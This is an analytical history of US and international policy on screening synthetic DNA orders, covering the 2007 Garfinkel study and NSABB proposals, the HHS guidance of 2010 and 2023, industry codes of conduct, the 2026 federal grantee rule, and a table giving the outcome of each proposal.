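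Only one of the study's four authors, Endy, was a synthetic biologist, and the 18-member core group included social scientists and specialists in law, policy and biosecurity. But people with a stake in the field were well represented. Four of the 18 came from the Venter Institute, which ETC Group said had applied for patents on a synthetic microbe. Other members included Church, Blue Heron's Mulligan and the Sloan Foundation's program officer. The group had no members from campaigning organizations like ETC Group.

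The group included Mulligan, yet it rated the most burdensome supplier option as the most effective, so the ratings do not look like an industry's attempt to escape regulation. Self-interest could still have influenced them, because Blue Heron already screened its orders and a screening requirement would have cost its less careful competitors more.

ETC Group was partly right about consultation. *New Policy Report Outlines Options for Governance of Synthetic Genomics* (2007), a press release from the J. Craig Venter Institute, describes a "public meeting" in Washington for policymakers, journalists, non-governmental groups and scientists, who could also send comments. The study calls the meeting "invitational". Either way, outside groups could respond, but only after the authors had drafted their preliminary options.

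The complaint about missing subjects concerns the study's scope. Garfinkel and colleagues limited themselves to bioterrorism, worker safety and the protection of communities and the environment near legitimate laboratories. They said that ownership, economic effects and ethics deserved thorough consideration, but did not provide it. They also excluded the deliberate release of engineered organisms and government weapons programs, the latter because, they argued, a government can evade its own rules. This scope is reasonable for a study of DNA orders but too narrow for a study of the "societal implications of synthetic genomics", which is how the project had been billed, according to ETC Group. Their 2008 article did discuss ownership and the ethics of creating life, and called for debate with citizens and civil organizations.

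The most practical objection came from Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a group that monitored biological weapons research. In the same news release, he called IBCs "a documented disaster" and said that the Venter Institute's own committee had failed to comply with existing rules. He considered the proposal to expand their work a cynical way to avoid effective governance. The study offers little evidence of that motive, since it acknowledges that IBCs had neglected existing duties and includes an option for stricter enforcement. But Portfolio 2 would give the committees new responsibilities, and only Portfolio 3 adds the stricter enforcement. The criticism also applies to option I-3, under which an IBC chair might decide which researchers can order pathogen DNA. If institutions did that job badly, the highest-rated option would lose much of its advantage over screening alone.

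Industry was happier with the study. Brent Erickson of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade association with more than 1,100 members, called it "a thoughtful and encouraging step in the right direction", according to Biotechdaily's *Report Formulates Strategies to Ensure Responsible Use of Synthetic Biology* (2007). He agreed that the industry must act to ensure responsible research, but he endorsed none of the 17 options in the remarks Biotechdaily quoted.

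## What did government and industry do with the proposals?

The US government formally received NSABB's report in March 2007, and federal agencies formed a working group on screening that June. On November 27, 2009, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance for providers. The final version took effect on October 13, 2010, almost four years after the date on NSABB's report. HHS only recommended that providers screen their orders, although NSABB had wanted the government to require screening.

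*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) gives two reasons for this choice, drawing on a 2010 article by Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons. As the science changed, officials could revise guidance more easily than Congress could revise a law. And because the guidance was voluntary, the government did not have to build a regulatory system to enforce it. Epstein was one of the 2007 study's four authors, so this is partly an insider's history. The first reason looks weaker in hindsight, because HHS took 13 years to revise its guidance.

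### What HHS asked providers to do

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) gave providers two basic responsibilities: to know who was receiving their DNA and whether it contained a "sequence of concern". For every order, the provider would record the customer's name, addresses and affiliation, and check the customer against federal lists of people and organizations under trade restrictions. It would also compare the sequence with those of select agents and, for foreign orders, with items on the Commerce Control List.

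After a match, the provider would check that the customer had a legitimate use for the DNA rather than automatically refuse the order. If doubts remained, it could call the nearest FBI coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. HHS also listed warning signs, such as a customer who wanted to pay in cash or have the package mislabeled. It recommended keeping order records for eight years, the time limit for charging someone with possessing a biological agent without a reasonable justification. These steps resemble options I-1 and I-4 in the 2007 study, without the government-approved software.

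HHS's draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) recommended that providers collect the name of the customer's biosafety officer, if there was one. The final version leaves the officer's name out of the information to collect on every order. HHS also rejected a shared list of approved customers, because the list would need constant updating and companies would have to share their customers' names. Option I-3 would have avoided the need to share names, because each institution would have kept its own list.

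### What the public comments changed

HHS received 22 responses to the draft, and sequence screening drew the most comment. The draft covered double-stranded DNA, the form in which providers usually sell genes, of at least 200 base pairs. Some commenters wanted to raise the threshold to 1,000, but more argued that 200 had no scientific basis. HHS agreed with the larger group and extended its recommendation to double-stranded DNA of any length, noting that most providers already screened all of it. It still left out oligos, which are typically single-stranded, because it considered them a harder starting point for making a dangerous agent and expected screening to significantly burden the companies that sold them.

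Commenters also disagreed with HHS about what to screen for. Several pointed out that genes from organisms outside the official lists could be dangerous too, and some wanted a curated database of such genes. HHS accepted the concern but replied that nobody knew enough about virulence to write clear criteria for those genes. It kept its "Best Match" method, which flags an order only if the closest known sequence belongs to a listed agent.

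Some commenters preferred that a person examine every known sequence above a certain level of similarity to the order. HHS answered that it had no consistent, non-arbitrary way to decide when such a result should trigger further review. NSABB had objected to the 85 percent clause in the smallpox statute for much the same reason.

According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, this was the first screening guidance that any national government had published. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher now at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed it as cheap, adaptable and easy for other countries to adopt, and opposed calls for stricter oversight. Some people in industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already accepted.

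### The industry codes of 2009

Companies wrote their own standards while the agencies deliberated. ICPS, the consortium founded in 2006, worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five German firms outside ICPS formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in April 2007 and began circulating a draft code of conduct in 2008.

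Under the IASB code, software would compare each order with GenBank, the public DNA database run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a human expert would determine the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before filling the order. Many providers already worked this way, but expert review was expensive and the price of DNA kept falling.

In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, announced a cheaper alternative in which software would check orders against a preselected list of worrying sequences, with no expert involved. Critics said the method was less effective than what many firms were already doing, and *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". The method's proponents had withdrawn it by September.

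The IASB finalized its code on November 3. On November 19 GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other firms announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol very similar to the IASB's. HHS published its draft guidance eight days later. The two companies that had tried to remove human review had thus agreed to it within months. This suggests that a company could not easily defend a visibly weaker standard than its competitors'.

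IGSC members would screen every order against a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one international reference database. The shared database did not exist yet, so companies used their own. An expert would review each match and accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it. Anyone ordering select agent or export-controlled sequences would have to explain the intended use. Members would keep screening records for eight years.

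Much of this was already in NSABB's report and the 2007 study, including the combination of sequence screening, customer screening and stored records. The codes were more specific about what happened after a match and, unlike HHS's draft, they covered orders under 200 base pairs. In 2017 the IGSC tightened its protocol by committing members to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to *bona fide* laboratories, and in 2020 it added a recommendation to screen pools of oligos. As Epstein and colleagues describe them, neither code required a biosafety officer's approval before a sale.

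### The problem of companies that don't join

The main objection to the voluntary approach is that a company can decline to join the consortium, ignore the guidance, and save money by doing so. Maurer made this point in 2006 when he proposed a boycott.

A 2015 review by Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman of the Venter Institute gave some support to both sides. They found that voluntary compliance was pervasive, which is encouraging compared with the guess in the 2007 study that a quarter of US gene firms did not screen. They also noted that federal grantees and contractors made up "a very large percentage" of American customers for double-stranded DNA. They argued that requiring these customers to buy only from companies that screened would give providers a strong incentive to comply. NSABB had recommended the same requirement in 2006. The review was not an independent check on the 2007 study's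 ideas, because Friedman had co-written that study.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that in 2024 major providers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones still did so inconsistently. One possible reason is that a small firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of expert staff.

### Oligos and benchtop machines

HHS had promised to review its guidance regularly. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) began a review in 2018, but it lapsed after a few meetings. HHS restarted the process in August 2020 with 25 questions for the public, published a draft in April 2022 and issued the final revision in October 2023.

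By then most commenters wanted screening to cover every kind of synthetic DNA. The revised guidance applies to DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded, of at least 50 nucleotides (the single-stranded equivalent of base pairs), so it covers longer oligos but leaves out many shorter ones. Commenters also warned that screening made up a growing share of an oligo's price, because synthesis was getting cheaper but the expert staff needed for screening were not.

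HHS also redefined a sequence of concern as one that contributes to toxicity or the ability to cause disease, whether or not it comes from a regulated organism. This is close to NSABB's idea of regulating genetic material by what it does, but that idea was still hard to apply. Several commenters found the definition ambiguous, and HHS acknowledged that a full database of such sequences might not exist yet.

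The 2023 guidance was also the first from HHS to cover benchtop synthesizers. According to the official summary in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, manufacturers should verify their customers and identify sequences of concern before a machine makes them. HHS also asked manufacturers to build screening and record-keeping into the machines. This is a better guard against misuse by anyone with access to a machine than the 2007 study's registration and licensing options would have been.

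### The rule for federal grantees

President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence, signed in October 2023, turned NSABB's purchasing condition into federal policy. It directed OSTP to write a screening framework and told funding agencies to make compliance a condition of their grants. OSTP released the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from companies that followed the framework. Companies could declare their own compliance because the government had not yet produced a way to verify it.

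The requirement was due to take effect on April 26, 2025, but President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January. On May 5 Trump signed another order on the safety of biological research, directing agencies to revise or replace the framework by August. It also called for a strategy by November 2025 to extend screening beyond federally funded research. By June 2026, Epstein and colleagues had seen neither a new or revised framework nor the strategy. Researchers told them they were unsure which rules applied, and some thought the 2024 framework had cancelled the 2023 guidance and then been withdrawn itself.

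The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider screening, summarizes the policy's main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through an approved screener. A recipient can lose its funding immediately for violations and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy comes into full force in October 2027, almost 21 years after NSABB's report.

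The new policy relies much less on companies' own declarations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test screeners against them, while HHS maintains a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The NIST testing is close to what Garfinkel and colleagues wanted under option I-1, which called for tested and certified software. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

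*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* story, reports specialists' comments on the policy. Drew Endy, who also co-wrote the 2007 study, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers only new machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back the many already in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers. Garfinkel and colleagues had predicted extra work for the officers under option I-3, but the new policy may bring it without the power to approve or stop an order that I-3 would have given them.

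The policy may considerably affect companies abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and a foreign company that wants federally funded customers will have to comply. Some large Chinese providers, including BGI, had already joined the IGSC.

### Screening required by law

The new policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories or to the companies that serve only them. NTI notes that the policy's preamble acknowledges the old problem of responsible firms competing against firms that skip safeguards. A future administration could revise the policy, as happened with the 2024 framework. As of early December 2026, no federal law required every American provider to screen its orders.

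Two bills in Congress would change that. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. It would require companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers, and would have the Department of Commerce draw up a list of sequences of concern. It also provides for audits and adversarial tests of companies' screening, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner article supporting the bill. A House bill on the security of DNA synthesis followed on August 31 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass them, and NTI wants the next Congress to combine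 them.

Parts of the industry now want the law to require screening. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter calling for such a requirement, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, which helped to organize the letter. The manufacturers have a commercial reason as well as a public one, since a law would impose the same costs on their competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb those costs more easily than small ones. Epstein and colleagues also describe skeptics who regard screening requirements as largely for show because research institutions already supervise the people who use synthetic DNA.

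States have made less progress. A Maryland bill of 2021 would have fined uncertified providers up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it after a technology trade group argued that the matter needed federal regulation. California passed a narrower law in 2022 that requires its state university system to write purchasing rules that favor providers with safeguards.

The European Union could make screening a legal requirement before the United States does. The EU Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen orders and check customers. Member states would audit the companies, and penalties could reach 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. It asks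 providers to have customers update their details every 18 months.

### What became of each proposal

The government acted sooner on NSABB's less ambitious proposals. By November 2009 the select agent program had published a document explaining how its rules applied to synthetic DNA, as NSABB had asked in Recommendation 1. NIH renamed its biosafety guidelines in 2013 to include synthetic nucleic acids explicitly. Congress never repealed section 175c, the smallpox statute, so researchers still depend on the Justice Department's narrow 2008 reading of it.

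Experts also carried out the study of a function-based system that NSABB had proposed. In August 2010 a National Research Council committee published *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, which found that nobody could yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. Select agents therefore could not yet be defined by function, which confirmed the doubts that had led NSABB to propose a study instead of a new system.

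The table shows the status of each proposal in early December 2026. "Weakened" means the government adopted the proposal with less force or narrower coverage than its authors described.

| Proposal | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **NSABB, 2006** | | |
| 1. Explain how the Select Agent Rules cover synthetic DNA | Adopted | Guidance online by 2009 |
| 2. Set common standards for screening and records | Weakened | Voluntary guidance in 2010 and 2023; NIST to write binding standards for suppliers to federal grantees |
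| 2. Require all providers to screen | Weakened | Voluntary since 2010; bills pending in Congress |
| 2. Make federal grantees and contractors buy from providers that screen | Delayed | Framework for grantees in 2024, withdrawn in 2025; replacement in full force from October 2027 |
| 2. Work toward universal standards | Weakened | UK guidance similar to HHS's, but no binding international standard |
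| 3. Repeal section 175c | Dropped | Still law, with a narrower official reading since 2008 |
| 3. Update biosafety guidance for synthetic DNA | Adopted | NIH Guidelines renamed in 2013 |
| 3. Reconcile the export list with the Select Agent Rules | Delayed | Lists still different in 2010, so HHS told providers to check foreign orders against both |
| 4. Study a system based on function | Adopted | National Research Council report in 2010; no replacement for the select agent list |
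| **2007 study, supplier options** | | |
| I-1, gene-length DNA: provider screens orders | Weakened | Voluntary from 2010; a condition of selling to federal grantees from 2027 |
| I-1, oligos | Delayed | Left out in 2010; voluntary from 2023 and a condition of selling to federal grantees from 2027, for 50 nucleotides or more |
| I-2, genes and oligos: biosafety officer approves customers | Dropped | Providers verify customers themselves |
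| I-3, genes and oligos: screening plus the officer's approval | Weakened | Screening survived without the officer's approval |
| I-4, gene-length DNA: provider stores order records | Weakened | Eight years recommended in 2010; a condition of selling to federal grantees from 2027 |
| I-4, oligos | Delayed | Left out in 2010; same condition from 2027, for 50 nucleotides or more |
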